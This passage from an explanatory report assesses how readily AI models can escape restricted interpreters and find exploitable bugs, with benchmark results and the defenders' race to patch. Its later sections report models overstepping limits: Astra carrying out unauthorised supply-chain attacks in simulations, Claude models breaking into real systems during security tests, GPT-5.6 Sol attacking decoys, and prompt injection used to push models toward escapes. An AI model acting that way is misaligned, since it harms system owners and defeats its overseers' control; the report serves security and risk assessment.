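Models can score well on tests built on old bugs by remembering the answers. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench for this reason, and GPT-6 Astra scored lower on the new version, though some of the drop may have come from harder bugs. Memory can't explain every result, because the organisers of the competitions that GPT-5 entered had written new tasks for them, and a model can't have memorised a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. Whether an escape was original also matters little to an operator, since a model can escape from an unpatched copy of vm2 using an old escape it remembers.

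Many tests also contain a planted flaw, but Irregular tested Astra on current software and hardware with nothing planted. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days. One of these flaws let it run code through a common browser's JavaScript engine, although the browser's own sandbox was switched off, as in Anthropic's Firefox test. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target in Irregular's tests.

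It's harder to know how much the experts who build the software around a model contribute to its results. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their agent before the AI vs. Humans competition. Petrov and Volkov's own team used Anthropic's ordinary coding program with a suitable prompt, solved the same number of tasks and finished one place behind. But in the Cyber Apocalypse competition, CAI solved 20 tasks and the ordinary program solved 5, because the team hadn't equipped it to work with other machines.

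Expert help seems to matter less with newer models. Developments Today's *Benchmarking a more dangerous capability frontier* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points out of 16 on a test of JavaScript engine bugs with occasional human nudges, and 9.55 without them. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. A few years ago, an attacker would have had to be a specialist to do this, though these users were still engineers at an AI company.

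### Whether defenders can get there first

An interpreter's developers can use the same models to find and fix its bugs before attackers do. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had found and validated more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software by February 2026. In the final of a DARPA competition, automated systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68% of those they found, at an average cost of $152 per task. Developers can also check new code before release, when no attacker has seen it.

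Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did with fuzzing, but warn of a difficult transition. By April 2026, when Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Finding a bug takes hours, but checking the report, writing a fix and persuading every user to install it can take months.

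Companies can give defenders a head start by releasing their strongest models to trusted developers first, but it is short. The Decoder reports that on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the leading closed models of four to five months earlier. The gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025. Open models are further behind on longer attacks. Redis took 140 days, about four and a half months, to publish a fix for the bug Wiz reported, which would have used up the whole head start on the shorter tasks.

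The defenders' prospects probably depend on the kind of sandbox. A small interpreter such as Monty has a limited amount of code, and each repaired memory bug leaves fewer to find. With vm2, a model can help the maintainers find holes faster, but new engine features and the library's own repairs keep opening more.

### Ability and inclination

Unlike human attackers, who have already decided to attack, models doing ordinary work normally have no reason to. They may well attempt escapes in very few of the scripts they write in ordinary use, but nobody has published a reliable figure for restricted interpreters.

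A model's inclination to break restrictions also varies with the situation. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked the decoy systems that tempted GPT-5.6 Sol, and never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions. But AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents found that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests because they pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment.

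An attacker can also use prompt injection to tell a model to attempt an escape, and the model's training to refuse is then one of the remaining obstacles. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator who runs untrusted code should plan for the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

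### An answer for each meaning of "readily"

For language-level restrictions, every answer below is an inference from tests on other targets.

| Meaning | Do models have the advantage? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Yes | Strong. The low cost per run is measured, but related attempts add less than the 92% calculation suggests. |
| Cost | Probably | Moderate. Anthropic's search costs are measured, but the comparison with human fees is inferred. |
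| Time | Yes against most people; less clear against the fastest | Moderate. Competition times support it, but many human times are estimates or include idle time. |
| Success rate | Yes against most competitors; not shown against the best teams | Moderate for CTF tasks and weak for restricted interpreters, where the newest models have no published human comparison. |
| Novelty | Not shown | Weak. Models find new bugs of familiar kinds, as most human attackers do, and a person found the Ladybird bug first. |
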